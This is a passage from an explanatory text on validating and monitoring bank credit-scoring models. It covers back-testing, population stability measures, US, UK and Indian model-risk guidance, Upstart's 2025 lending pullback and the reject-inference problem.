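Validators can partly make up for this by perturbing the data, that is, changing some inputs and checking how the PDs respond. A small change should usually have a small effect. If our applicant's monthly income rose from $5,000 to $5,050 and her PD jumped from 4 percent to 13, the bank would refuse a comfortably profitable applicant because she earned $50 more a month. PDs from tree models do change in steps, so the validator looks for steps that are implausibly large or close to a cut-off.

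She can also change many applications at once. For example, raising every card balance by 20 percent gives a rough idea of how many applicants would cross a cut-off if households borrowed more. This test does not predict how many would default, because the model's weights still come from the original loans.

### Replaying old applications

The bank can also run old applications through the new model, using the information it had at the time. Some lenders use this for a swap-set analysis, which compares the applicants the old and new models would approve. Suppose the bank reruns 10,000 applications, leaving referrals aside for now.

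| | New model approves | New model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Old model approved | 6,000 | 500 |
| Old model refused | 500 | 3,000 |

The approval rate is 65 percent under both models, but switching models would change the answer for 1,000 people. A report that gave only the totals would not show these changes.

The bank lent to the 500 people who lose approval, so it knows whether they repaid. If 70 of them defaulted, the bank lost $76,000 on the group, using the earlier figures of $800 earned on a repaid loan and $6,000 lost on a default, which is solid evidence for the new model. The 500 who gain approval have an average PD of 6 percent under the new model, which implies a profit of $196,000. But the bank refused these people, so it has no repayment records to check that estimate against. Nearly three-quarters of the apparent gain of $272,000 therefore depends on the new model's own PDs.

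A swap-set analysis can also show what kinds of applicants are in each group. If most of those losing approval have short credit histories, the bank would do well to find out why before it launches the model. Some lenders use explanation tools to do this.

A replay is also useful for planning. If the new model would put 2,600 of the 10,000 applications in the referral band instead of 2,000, the 600 extra reviews would cost $24,000 at $40 each, and the bank would need the staff to do them. The replay cannot show what the underwriters would have decided in those 600 cases. It also cannot show who will apply in future, since better terms for one kind of borrower may attract more of them.

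### From the tested model to the working one

At many banks, developers have traditionally handed the finished model to technology staff, who rewrite it in the code that processes live applications. Rewriting can introduce errors that no earlier test could catch. Our applicant owes $6,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit. If the developers recorded her card use as 0.6 and the live system records it as 60, a tree that separates borrowers above and below 0.9 will group her with borrowers who have used more than 90 percent of their limits.

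The basic check is to run the same applications through the developers' version of the model and the version rewritten for live use, then compare the probabilities of default (PDs) one by one. Some banks now avoid the rewriting by using the developers' calculations directly. They may also package the model with the exact software it needs, so that an update elsewhere does not change its results.

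Validators may have to repeat some of their tests if the model changes after validation, even slightly. For example, the developers might remove an input because the compliance team cannot explain it properly to refused applicants.

### The US guidance of April 2026

US regulators do not require this sequence of tests. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued joint guidance on April 17, 2026 that lists out-of-time testing only as one of several methods a bank may use. The Federal Reserve's letter issuing the guidance, SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, which had guided model validation since 2011.

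The new definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, so it is narrower than the 2011 one, which covered almost any quantitative method that turned data into estimates. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's memo, concludes that the agencies wanted fewer systems to count as models. Our bank's old regression and its new tree model both still count. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) suggests that some methods for sorting customers into similar groups may not count, although a bank could use such groups to choose which scorecard to apply.

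The amount of validation a model needs depends largely on its materiality, which the agencies define by the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business depends on its output. A bank can measure exposure in dollars, for instance by the size of the loan portfolio. A model that decides most of a bank's personal loans is clearly material. If the bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to keep a record of it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it matter more. The agencies also note that a sound model can be risky when used for the wrong purpose, as our bank's would be if someone used it to approve five-year car loans.

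"Effective challenge" requires reviewers to have the expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing that managers such as the head of lending act on their findings.

Banks normally finish validation before they first use a model, but the agencies accept exceptions for reasons such as an urgent business need. If unemployment jumped and the old model was plainly failing, our bank might launch the new one early. It should tell the people who rely on the model about its known limitations, and either restrict its use or monitor it more closely. It could, for example, cap loans at $5,000 and send every newly approved applicant to an underwriter. CRA adds that early launches should be rare and should come with a deadline for finishing validation.

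The focus on banks with more than $30 billion in assets is also new. The 2011 letter had no size threshold, though the FDIC set one of $1 billion when it adopted the text in 2017. The guidance can still apply to a bank below $30 billion that uses many models or complicated ones.

### What regulators can still enforce

The 2011 letter was never legally binding, but according to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners long treated it as if it were. Departing from the guidance no longer draws criticism in itself, so more depends on the agencies' remaining power to act against breaches of law and "unsafe or unsound" practices.

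In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC narrowed the meaning of "unsafe or unsound practice". The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) describes the new test. A practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudence, and it must either have already materially harmed the bank's finances or, if it continues, be likely to do so or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. The standard for a "matter requiring attention", a formal supervisory finding, is somewhat lower. Examiners need only show that such harm could reasonably be expected, and they can also issue one for an actual violation of banking law. The rule takes effect on November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the two agencies in issuing it.

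Suppose OCC examiners find in December that a bank never validated the model behind a small card programme, which has performed well so far. They could make an informal "supervisory observation", which the bank may decide not to act on, but they would probably struggle to justify anything stronger. If the model had also caused the bank to send unlawful notices to applicants it refused, the examiners could act on that breach even if the bank had lost very little money. Large and complex banks can expect less leeway than this example suggests, because the rule lowers the threshold for material harm as a bank's risks increase.

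### Sharper attention or weaker discipline?

The case for the new guidance starts from validators' limited time. Under the 2011 letter, banks were supposed to review every model at least once a year, including ones that hardly affected anything. A team that spends less time on those low-impact models can spend more on rebuilding the main credit model or looking for leakage. CRA reports mixed reactions among model-risk specialists but thinks many welcome the chance to concentrate on models behind material decisions. It also argues that banks will have to measure exposure more carefully and justify the cutoffs they choose. CRA sells advice on this work, so it has some interest in the work being demanding. *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, from the industry body ProSight, also says banks will have to defend their choices.

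The opposing argument is that a bank's management now decides which models matter, and it also wants to lend. The hosts of a Compliance Podcast Network episode contrast the OCC's earlier 109 pages of guidance with the current 12, and say the new text gives banks little practical direction. They expect compliance and audit staff to lose leverage. That seems plausible, because a validator who wanted more time could once warn colleagues that examiners would object to an unfinished review, and that warning is now much less persuasive. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

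For a large lender's main credit model, the difference may be small, since the model is material under either approach and a serious fault could be very costly. The weaker discipline is more likely to affect models that management has classed as immaterial. Measuring importance in money can also understate harm to applicants. The agencies now define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, but a model that wrongly refuses thousands of good applicants for small loans might cost the bank only modest profits, while the applicants bear much of the harm. CRA advises banks to count non-financial consequences too, though the guidance gives them less reason to. Both cases are still predictions, mostly from people who advise banks or comment on them.

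### The UK approach

The UK's closest equivalent is *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect in May 2024. SS1/23 applies to UK banks and similar firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. It has no asset threshold like the American one.

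The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority defines a model more broadly than the US guidance does, because the output does not have to be a number. It also wants firms to consider similar controls for complex sets of rules that materially affect decisions, even if they are not models. A single cap at 45 percent of income would probably avoid such controls in both countries, but a set of fifty interacting policy rules might get a proper review in the UK and fall outside the guidance in the US.

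The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is also more specific about responsibility. It expects the board to approve the bank's policy on model risk and appoint a senior person to answer for it, and the bank to assess itself against the PRA's principles every year. The US agencies dropped most of their specific expectations of boards in April. The UK principles are still supervisory expectations, and the PRA clarified in an amendment that same month that banks do not have to meet them to get permission to use internal models.

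### Who can refuse approval

Neither regulator specifies who must approve a credit model, so banks decide this in their own policies and might give the final decision to a senior risk officer or a committee. In the UK, whoever approves the model should also make sure the bank carries out the validators' recommended fixes. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes control staff who can restrict a model's use, recommend approval with conditions or allow a temporary exception.

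At some banks, validators may only give an opinion, which a committee can overrule. To judge how much influence they have, an examiner could ask whether the head of lending can launch a model over their objection, who else would have to approve it, and when this last happened.

Validators can also lose independence by advising developers too closely. Formal validation begins when a model is nearly finished, and an objection to the basic data at that stage can delay the project by months. Many banks therefore ask validators to comment on important design choices during development. FinRegLab supports this, provided that the formal review stays independent. But a validator who advised the developers to keep pandemic-era loans in the data may be reluctant to conclude later that those loans made the model unreliable.

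The UK authority says that validators should take no part in developing a model and have no stake in its approval. Banks can support this independence by giving validators separate managers and incentives, or by having another independent party review their test results. The 2011 US letter gave more detail and suggested linking validators' pay to the quality of their reviews, but the new guidance no longer mentions this link.

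These safeguards leave room for early advice if validators only raise objections and let the developers decide how to meet them. Early advice may even protect independence in one respect, because rejecting a finished model that the lending unit has already built into its growth plans takes much more courage than questioning its data early in development. A bank that wants both early advice and an independent final review can keep a written record of the early comments and give the final review to a different validator.

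## Back-testing predictions against repayments

The tests in the previous section used loans whose outcomes the developers could already look up. Once a model is used to decide live applications, the bank can run a stricter test by recording each PD before the loan's outcome is known and later comparing predicted with actual defaults. The gap between the two is easy to calculate, but it is harder to decide how large a gap should worry the bank and what to do during the years before the outcomes are known.

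### Keeping the original prediction

On the day our applicant applies, the bank stores her PD of 4 percent with the inputs, the date, the sales channel and the model version. Analysts must not recalculate the PD later, because her 2028 credit report will reflect any financial trouble she had in 2027. A PD based on that report would look misleadingly accurate, just as leaked data make a new model look more accurate than it is.

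The bank then waits for the outcome period to end. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest case. A lender takes on 100 customers with an average PD of 5 percent over 12 months, and a year later checks whether about five of them defaulted. A group this small provides only a weak test, because nine or more defaults would occur about 6 percent of the time even if every PD were right.

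The back-test has to use the same definition of default as the model. If the model defines default as three missed payments and the analysts count two, they will find more defaults than the model predicted even if it is accurate. They also need a rule for loans that end early. A loan repaid in full after eight months counts as a good outcome, but if the bank sold the loan instead, it may never learn whether the borrower repaid. If the bank tends to sell its weakest loans, leaving them out of the back-test will make the model look better than it is.

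Analysts next group the loans by score or PD, and also by vintage, which means all the loans made in the same period. Without vintages, new lending can hide repayment problems. If 4 percent of a bank's 10,000 loans are in arrears and it makes another 10,000 this month, the share in arrears falls to 2 percent, although no borrower has caught up on a payment.

All these loans went to applicants the bank approved, so a back-test leaves out everyone the bank refused. The next section deals with that gap.

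### Ranking and calibration

A model can put borrowers in the wrong order of risk, or it can get the order right but the probabilities of default wrong. Bankers use "rank-ordering" for the ability to order borrowers by risk and "calibration" for agreement between predicted and observed default rates.

Suppose the bank made 10,000 three-year loans in 2022 and their terms have ended. The table compares the defaults that the model's PDs implied with two hypothetical outcomes.

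| PD at application | Loans | Expected defaults | Defaults if risk doubled | Defaults if ranking weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 | 100 | 200 | 160 |
| 4% | 3,000 | 120 | 240 | 130 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 200 | 400 | 130 |
| Total | 10,000 | 420 | 840 | 420 |
| AUC | | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Gini | | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The AUC, short for "area under the curve", has a convenient interpretation. Pick one defaulter and one borrower who repaid, both at random. The AUC is the chance that the model gave the defaulter the higher PD, with a tie counting as half. With the expected defaults, 420 defaulters and 9,580 good borrowers form 4,023,600 pairs. The model orders 2,144,000 of these correctly and ties on 1,195,600, so the AUC is

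$$\frac{2{,}144{,}000 + 0.5\times 1{,}195{,}600}{4{,}023{,}600}\approx 0.68$$

Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. The Gini coefficient rescales the same information so that guessing gives zero:

$$\text{Gini} = 2\,\text{AUC} - 1$$

An analyst finds the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic by working from the riskiest loans to the safest, comparing the share of all defaulters found so far with the share of all good borrowers. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If defaults match the predictions, the 10 percent band contains 48 percent of the defaulters and 19 percent of the good borrowers, which gives a gap of 0.29.

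None of these ranking measures detects the doubling of risk. The AUC even rises slightly, because the riskier bands still have higher default rates. The bank expected to earn $120 on each loan in the 10 percent band, but at a default rate of 20 percent it loses $560 per loan. Expected profit on all 10,000 loans drops from about $5.1 million to $2.3 million.

If the ranking weakens, the bank still gets the 420 defaults it expected, so a manager who checks only the total will miss the problem. But 3.2 percent of the borrowers rated safest default instead of the expected 2 percent, and 6.5 percent of those rated riskiest default instead of 10 percent. The bank has therefore been charging the safest group too little for its risk and the riskiest group too much. In the extreme case, the model would give every applicant a PD of 4.2 percent, which would be perfectly calibrated overall but useless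 for choosing between applicants.

AUC can fall even when the model has not deteriorated. Suppose the bank stops lending to the 10 percent band and every remaining PD is correct. The model's AUC still drops from 0.68 to 0.59, because the remaining borrowers are more alike and therefore harder to rank.

### Are 125 defaults too many?

Take only the 5,000 loans with a PD of 2 percent. The bank expected 100 defaults, and suppose 125 occurred. If one borrower's default tells the bank nothing about another's, the number of defaults follows a binomial distribution, and its standard deviation (the usual size of a chance departure from the average) is

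$$\sqrt{np(1-p)} = \sqrt{5000\times 0.02\times 0.98}\approx 9.9$$

An excess of 25 defaults is about 2.5 standard deviations. If the model were correct, an excess that large would occur less than one time in a hundred, so an analyst using this formula would probably report that the model understates risk.

But defaults are not independent. Borrowers face the same job market and the same rise in prices, so bad luck tends to reach many of them in the same year. If each pair of borrowers has a default correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation becomes

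$$\sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}$$

If *ρ* is 0.002, the effect on any two borrowers is nearly negligible. When the bank learns that one defaulted, the chance that the other did rises from 2 percent to about 2.2 percent. But 5,000 loans contain about 12.5 million pairs, and their combined effect raises the standard deviation of the default count from 9.9 to about 33. The excess of 25 defaults is then about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and a correct model would produce at least 125 defaults in roughly one vintage out of five.

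A correlation of 0.002 is equivalent to an underlying default rate that averages 2 percent but typically varies by about 0.6 percentage points from year to year. The model may well be right about the average even in a year when defaults are unusually high.

A larger portfolio helps less than it seems to, because borrowers in the same year all experience the same economy. With 50,000 loans, the bank would expect 1,000 defaults. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be about 3 percent of that number, so even a small prediction error would stand out. With the correlation, it is about 31 percent, compared with 33 percent for 5,000 loans.

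### Setting the alarm

A bank that ignored correlation might set an alarm at two standard deviations above the expected number of defaults, or 120 defaults. With correlated defaults, a good model would set it off about one year in four. Staff would investigate, find nothing wrong, and after a few false alarms stop taking it seriously.

Allowing for correlation raises the two-standard-deviation alarm threshold to about 166 defaults, but a threshold that high can miss a model that underestimates risk. If the true PD were 3 percent instead of the model's 2 percent, the bank would expect 150 defaults, and the alarm would not trigger about two times in three. No threshold on a single vintage can rule out both false alarms and missed underestimates.

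One sensible arrangement is to have an analyst spend a few days looking for a cause at 120 defaults, and to require the bank to act at 166 unless somebody can explain the excess. The bank should set tighter limits where an error would cost more. On the earlier assumptions, loans with a PD of 2 percent remain comfortably profitable if the PD should be 3, but if a PD of 10 percent should be 15, an expected gain of $120 becomes an expected loss of $220.

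More vintages help, but three bad years in a row may all belong to one recession, in which case they provide less evidence than three independent years would. Comparing loans within a vintage is often more useful, because they all went through the same economy. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 loans came through a comparison website. If those produced 45 defaults against an expected 20, while the other 4,000 produced exactly the 80 expected, the economy is a poor explanation for the difference. Even allowing for the correlation, the website's defaults are more than three standard deviations above the expected number. An analyst who divides the loans in fifty such ways will find some alarming results by chance, so it is better to choose the important channels and regions in advance.

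A bank would normally estimate *ρ* from how widely its default rates varied in the past. A bank with ten calm years of data will estimate a correlation that is too low, and so underestimate how much defaults can rise in a recession. The April 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies gives no number for any of this. It describes material errors and persistent deviations beyond the bank's own thresholds as possible reasons to change a model.

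### What the bank can watch in the meantime

If our applicant takes out her loan at the start of January 2026 and her first payment is due in February, she cannot be 90 days overdue until May. The bank won't have the full three-year result until January 2029. By then it will have used the same model to lend for three more years, unless it had other reasons to stop.

Early arrears give the quickest evidence from actual repayments. Suppose that in past vintages 1 percent of loans were a month behind after six months, and 4 percent eventually defaulted. If 1.5 percent of the 2026 vintage is a month behind at the same age, scaling up in proportion gives a forecast final default rate of 6 percent. This forecast is rough, because a new collections team might cure more of the early arrears, or a payment holiday might postpone them.

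Other signals come from applications, so they are available within days. If the approval rate falls from 65 to 58 percent with no change in policy, either the applicants or the data have changed. The adverse action reasons can help locate the change. FinRegLab reports that some banks review how often each reason appears, because a shift may indicate a different mix of applicants.

Amit Das and Suryadip Ghoshal, who founded the analytics company Think360.ai, argue in the Hindustan Times that when underwriters repeatedly override a model in similar cases, their decisions are also evidence about the model. If underwriters keep approving self-employed applicants whom the model rates as poor risks, the model may be misreading irregular income. But the underwriters may be too generous, and only later repayments can settle the question. Das and Ghoshal add that very few overrides could mean either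 that the model is good or that staff have stopped questioning it.

They recommend looking for several signals that move together. That seems right if the signals are reasonably independent. For example, a fall in the approval rate and a rise in refusals for high card use may both reflect the same event.

### The population stability index

The most widely used early measure compares today's applicants with the people on whom developers built the model. Analysts divide both populations into the same groups and calculate the population stability index, or PSI. With *e* as a group's expected share, taken from the development data, and *a* as its actual share now,

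$$\text{PSI} = \sum (a-e)\ln\frac{a}{e}$$

Suppose applicants with PDs of 2, 4 and 10 percent originally made up 50, 30 and 20 percent of the total, and now make up 40, 30 and 30 percent. The 2 percent group contributes (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40/0.50), or about 0.022. The 4 percent group contributes 0 and the 10 percent group contributes about 0.041, for a total of about 0.06.

The average PD of these applicants has risen from 4.2 to 5.0 percent, so if the bank approved them all, it should expect nearly a fifth more defaults. The PSI of 0.06 would still not be flagged under a common rule of thumb, in which a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one.

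du Pisanie and colleagues explain why critics distrust the fixed thresholds. The index varies by chance, and how much it varies depends on the number of applications and groups. For ten equal groups and only 100 applications, standard statistical theory puts the average PSI at about 0.09 even if nothing has changed, and it would exceed 0.1 roughly one time in three. With 100,000 applications, chance alone would hardly move it above zero. The same 0.1 is therefore weak evidence at a small lender and overwhelming evidence at a large one.

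A population stability index (PSI) threshold can also miss a real shift. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) describes simulated data in which one variable had changed enough for its average PSI to exceed 0.25, yet the PSI was below 0.25 in 27.5 percent of the samples.

Replacing the rule of thumb with a statistical significance test doesn't solve the problem, because with enough data a test will detect changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine 100,000 customers whose split between men and women moves from 50/50 to 50.5/49.5. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, used here to compare two populations instead of defaulters and good borrowers, gives a p-value of 0.15 percent, which would normally count as strong evidence of change, but the PSI is only about 0.0001.

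They propose other measures, including one based on effect size that does not depend on the number of applications. It divides each group's change in share by √(*e*(1 − *e*)), where *e* is the group's original share, then averages the results using the original shares as weights. They suggest treating anything above 0.1 as practically significant. Our shift from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30 gives 0.15, so it is significant under this convention but not under the other, which is a good reason to treat both thresholds as prompts for a closer look. Their simplest proposal adds up the smaller of the old and new shares in each group. Here that gives 90 percent, which a manager can understand as the overlap between the old and new populations.

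### What the index leaves out

The PSI measures data drift, which is a change in the applicants, but not concept drift, which is a change in how their characteristics relate to default. A high PSI does not mean that the PDs are wrong, because the index can rise when the bank attracts riskier applicants and the model correctly gives them higher PDs. The index can also stay at zero while the model fails. If local factories close, for example, people with the same incomes and card balances as before may default twice as often.

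Sometimes the recorded data change even though the people have not changed. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit files for marketing, which adds an enquiry to each record. A model that treats more than two recent enquiries as a bad sign will then raise people's PDs for no good reason. The PSI for enquiries will move, but somebody has to call the credit bureau or study the records to find out why.

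Analysts can investigate every alarm for a model with a dozen inputs, but a machine-learning model may have far more. If 1,000 stable inputs each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm every month, staff would receive about 50 false alarms a month. FinRegLab points out that such a model's inputs can differ enormously in importance. Some banks therefore give more weight to the inputs that contribute most to the predictions. They investigate a jump in missed payments immediately but can leave a similar jump in an obscure variable for later.

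The bank can also calculate a PSI for the PDs themselves, as in the example above. This gives each input as much influence as it has in the model, but changes in the inputs can cancel out. If incomes and card balances both rise, the distribution of PDs may look much as before, even though the bank is now lending to a different kind of borrower. For models that rely on combinations of inputs, FinRegLab also mentions looking for unusual combinations. For example, high card limits and low incomes may each be as common as before but appear together far more often.

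### Choosing a response

The repair depends on which property has failed. If defaults have doubled in every band, the ranking is sound and the bank can recalibrate by attaching new PDs to the same scores. In a logistic regression, a developer can do this by raising the constant *b₀*. Adding 0.69 doubles everyone's odds of default, so a PD of 10 percent becomes 18.2 percent. For a tree model, developers usually add a conversion table or a small formula after the main calculation.

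Moving the cut-off can produce almost the same approvals as recalibrating the model. The break-even PD in our example is 11.8 percent, so if true default rates are twice the model's figures, the bank can refuse everyone above a stated PD of 5.9 percent. This is faster, but the bank will still use the understated PDs to set prices and credit limits. It also has to move the cut-off back if developers later recalibrate the model. Otherwise, it will refuse people with a true PD of 8 percent, on whom it would expect to earn $256 each.

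Recalibrating to an unusual period can also do harm. Because of the payment pauses during the pandemic, a bank that back-tested loans from 2019 may have found fewer defaults than it had predicted. If the bank had lowered its PDs to match, it would have been assuming that the pauses were permanent.

When only some borrowers are affected, a bank can use an overlay, an adjustment that staff make to the model's output. After a failed monsoon, for example, an Indian lender might add three percentage points to the PDs of farming households in the affected districts. The lender has no matured loans to calculate that figure from, so it relies on expert judgement. An expiry date would prevent the overlay from staying in place just because nobody remembered to remove it.

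None of these adjustments will restore a weakened ranking, so developers need to refit the model, estimating its weights or trees again from newer loans, or build another with different inputs. Refitting is subject to the same delay as back-testing, because the newest loans have no final outcomes. FinRegLab reports that banks refit underwriting models less often than fraud models, which need updating as criminals change their methods. Many banks define limits within which a refitted model needs testing but not the full validation of a new model. They also decide in advance which changes count as significant, such as using the model for another product.

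A more serious or unexplained fault calls for restrictions. The bank can lower its maximum loan, close a sales channel or send more applications to underwriters while it investigates. The next step is to withdraw the model, but only if the bank has another realistic way to make decisions. Without one, it will be tempted to keep using a model it no longer trusts. Das and Ghoshal suggest the last validated model, a conservative set of rules or extra manual underwriting, and they stress that the substitute must handle normal volumes. Our bank refers 2,000 of every 10,000 applications. At $40 each, reviewing all 10,000 would cost $400,000 instead of $80,000 and require about five times as many underwriters, whom the bank could not hire in a week.

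Stopping a good model also harms people, especially applicants with short credit histories whom cruder rules would refuse. Das and Ghoshal therefore want lenders to decide in advance who can restrict a model if the validators object and the lending unit wants to continue. With $2 million of loans going out each day, there is a strong case for letting the validators impose a temporary restriction and leaving the permanent decision to a committee.

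### India's rules on switching models off

In June 2026, the Reserve Bank of India set out these powers in unusual detail in its draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*, which covered banks, finance companies and credit bureaus. If a model's risk exceeded the limit an institution had set, the institution was to act promptly, for instance by restricting, repairing or retiring the model, and report to its board's risk committee. Lenders were also to monitor AI models for data drift and concept drift.

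The draft called for ways to override, suspend or deactivate AI models, "including kill-switch arrangements". This was in a section on human oversight, which also covered regular reviews of automated decisions and the risk of tired staff relying too heavily on the output. Under a separate provision on business continuity, institutions were to plan a fallback, such as a backup system or manual work, for any model that became unavailable or performed badly. Without a fallback, a lender that switched off its model would be unable to assess applicants and would have to stop lending.

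The Reserve Bank issued the final guidance on December 3, 2026, and kept the expectation that lenders should be able to override or shut down AI models, according to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*. It declined to set uniform standards for kill switches and gave no deadline for implementing the principles. It also dropped a proposal to make lenders keep records of retired models for ten years, and excluded purely rule-based systems from its definition of a model, much as the US agencies had done in April.

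A lender therefore still has to decide what evidence would justify using the switch and who may use it. The central bank describes the text as guidance that institutions should adapt to their size and risks. This flexibility is useful because the central bank regulates both large commercial banks and rural co-operatives, but it also lets a lender satisfy the wording with a procedure it has never rehearsed.

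*RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* (Kumari, 2026) reports that lenders without access to a purchased model's design or training data may now use other checks, including back-testing and comparison with set benchmarks, but remain accountable for the results. To back-test a newly purchased model, a lender would still need the vendor to score the lender's past applications.

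### Upstart in 2025

The models at Upstart, an American online lending marketplace, respond to economic signals, unlike a bank's fixed model. In the third quarter of 2025, their response reduced lending as demand was growing.

Upstart (2025) said on its earnings call that it had received more than two million applications, over 30 percent more than in the previous quarter. Its risk models had reacted to signals about the wider economy by moderately reducing approvals and raising interest rates. Its conversion rate fell from 23.9 to 20.6 percent. Upstart's published index of economic risk had risen modestly in July and August.

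Upstart reported 428,056 loans for the quarter. At the earlier conversion rate, the same number of applications would have produced about 497,000 loans, or 69,000 more. Some applicants may have rejected a higher interest rate, and the mix of applicants may have changed, so the models did not necessarily refuse all of those people. Upstart arranged about $2.9 billion of lending, compared with the $3.3 billion or so that analysts had expected, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals*.

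Upstart's chief executive, Dave Girouard, said in a November 4 press release that the platform was "performing exactly as designed". The American Banker article, by Carter Pape, reports that he also called the tightening a "speed bump" and admitted that the model was "overreacting". Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies found the explanation confusing. Both descriptions could be true, since a system can work as designed and still overreact if the design makes it too sensitive.

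The drop in lending that disappointed investors does not establish that the model was wrong, because the same caution would have looked wise if a wave of defaults had followed the economic signals. Judging the model requires a back-test that compares the raised PDs with actual defaults on the loans Upstart made that summer. If defaults come in well below those PDs, particularly among borrowers close to the cut-off, the model probably overreacted. The AUC would be a poor guide because raising everyone's predicted risk by a similar proportion would leave the ranking of borrowers almost unchanged.

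Human review of individual files would not have revealed the problem either. Upstart had fully automated 91 percent of the quarter's loans, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*, and an underwriter reviewing one of the others could not have told from a single applicant whether the economic adjustment was too large. Staff could see the conversion rate falling within weeks, but they would have needed independent evidence about the economy, such as arrears on loans made that spring, to judge whether the fall was justified.

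## The missing outcomes of refused applicants

Back-testing can show a bank which loans it should have refused, because those borrowers stop paying. If the bank refuses someone who would have repaid, she has no loan to repay or default on, so the back-test can't show that refusing her was a mistake.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes a common response, which is to build and test the model on approved borrowers as if they were the whole population. But approved borrowers are an awkward sample to learn from. Banasik points out in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection* that those who default are unlikely to look radically different from good customers, since they are in the data only because the bank once thought them safe.

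### How much the bank doesn't know

Suppose 10,000 people apply, the bank approves 8,000, and 2 percent of those default. That makes 160 known defaults. If the bank had lent to everyone, the 2,000 refused applicants could have added anything from no defaults to 2,000, so the overall default rate lies between

$$\frac{160+0}{10{,}000}=1.6\%\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{160+2{,}000}{10{,}000}=21.6\%$$

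The gap of 20 percentage points is the share of applicants the bank refused, so a bank with ten times as many applications and the same approval rate would have the same gap. Bounds like these are associated with the economist Charles Manski, whom *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) cites.

The range is much wider for a lender that refuses most people. Bücker analyses 1,839,397 applications made in 2014 to Lending Club, an American online lender, which funded 223,102 of them and recorded 41,161 defaults. The default rate was 18.4 percent among funded loans, but it could have been anywhere from 2.2 to 90.1 percent among all applicants.

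The extremes are implausible, but a bank needs an assumption to rule them out. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) limits how far the odds of an outcome can differ between observed and hidden cases with the same recorded characteristics. Suppose our bank has approved a few people like each of the 2,000 it refused, and 10 percent of those borrowers defaulted. If the refused applicants' odds of default are between half and double those of their approved counterparts, their default rate is between 5.3 and 18.2 percent, and the overall rate is between 2.7 and 5.2 percent. This range is much more useful, but someone has to choose the factor of two, and the repayment data can't confirm it.

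The method also needs a few borrowers who are similar to the refused applicants. In 2014, the lowest credit score Lending Club funded was 662, and 66 percent of the applications it declined had scores below that, so it had no borrowers with scores comparable to those applicants'.

### Why the challenger's new approvals can't be tested

In the earlier swap-set example, the new model, or challenger, would approve 500 people whom the old one refused, and it predicts that 30 of them would default. The bank would break even at about 59 defaults and lose $110,000 at 75. Because these applicants were refused, the bank has no repayment records to show which figure is closest.

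Running the challenger in the background for a year doesn't help, because it produces more predictions but no loans to check them against. The same problem applies to every approval that a second-look model adds. *The Challenger* (Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues, 2025) sensibly defines the gain from switching models as the difference between the models' expected monetary returns, but to calculate it for these 500 people, the bank would need to know how they would have repaid.

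Back-testing therefore corrects a model only when it is too generous. If a model is too generous to self-employed applicants, the bank will see it in their defaults within a few years, but if the model is too harsh, the bank makes few loans to them and the next model has even fewer to learn from.

### Guessing from the people who were approved

"Reject inference" means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. The simplest method is extrapolation, in which the bank applies a model built on approved borrowers to the people it refused. This assumes that two applicants with the same recorded data carry the same risk, even if the bank approved one and refused the other. Statisticians call outcomes "missing at random" when this assumption holds, even though the bank does not refuse applicants at random.

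Extrapolation also assumes that the pattern continues where the bank has no loans. Suppose the bank has never lent to anyone scoring below 600, and the PD at 600 is 10 percent. A regression in which the odds of default double with each 50-point drop in score gives an applicant at 550 a PD of 18.2 percent. A tree model has no loans below 600 to split, so it may group her with the borrowers at 600 and give her 10 percent. The bank can't tell from its own records which estimate is right.

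Reweighting gives an approved loan more weight when the bank approved a smaller share of similar applicants. If it approved one in five, each of those loans counts five times when developers fit the new model. The method relies on the same assumption about recorded data, and it works badly when the bank rarely approves some kinds of applicant. In the German bank data that Bücker analyses, the lender accepted 63.4 percent of existing customers but only 6.5 percent of new ones, and one borrower represented 307 applicants. By a standard measure, the weighted data held about as much information as 342 applications, out of 9,780.

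With parceling, staff assume that refused applicants are riskier than approved ones with the same score. If 10 percent of approved borrowers in a score band defaulted, they might label 15 percent of the refused applicants in that band as defaulters. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that this can work even when outcomes are not missing at random, provided that staff get the adjustment right. The bank has no data from which to work out the right adjustment.

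### What underwriters know and don't write down

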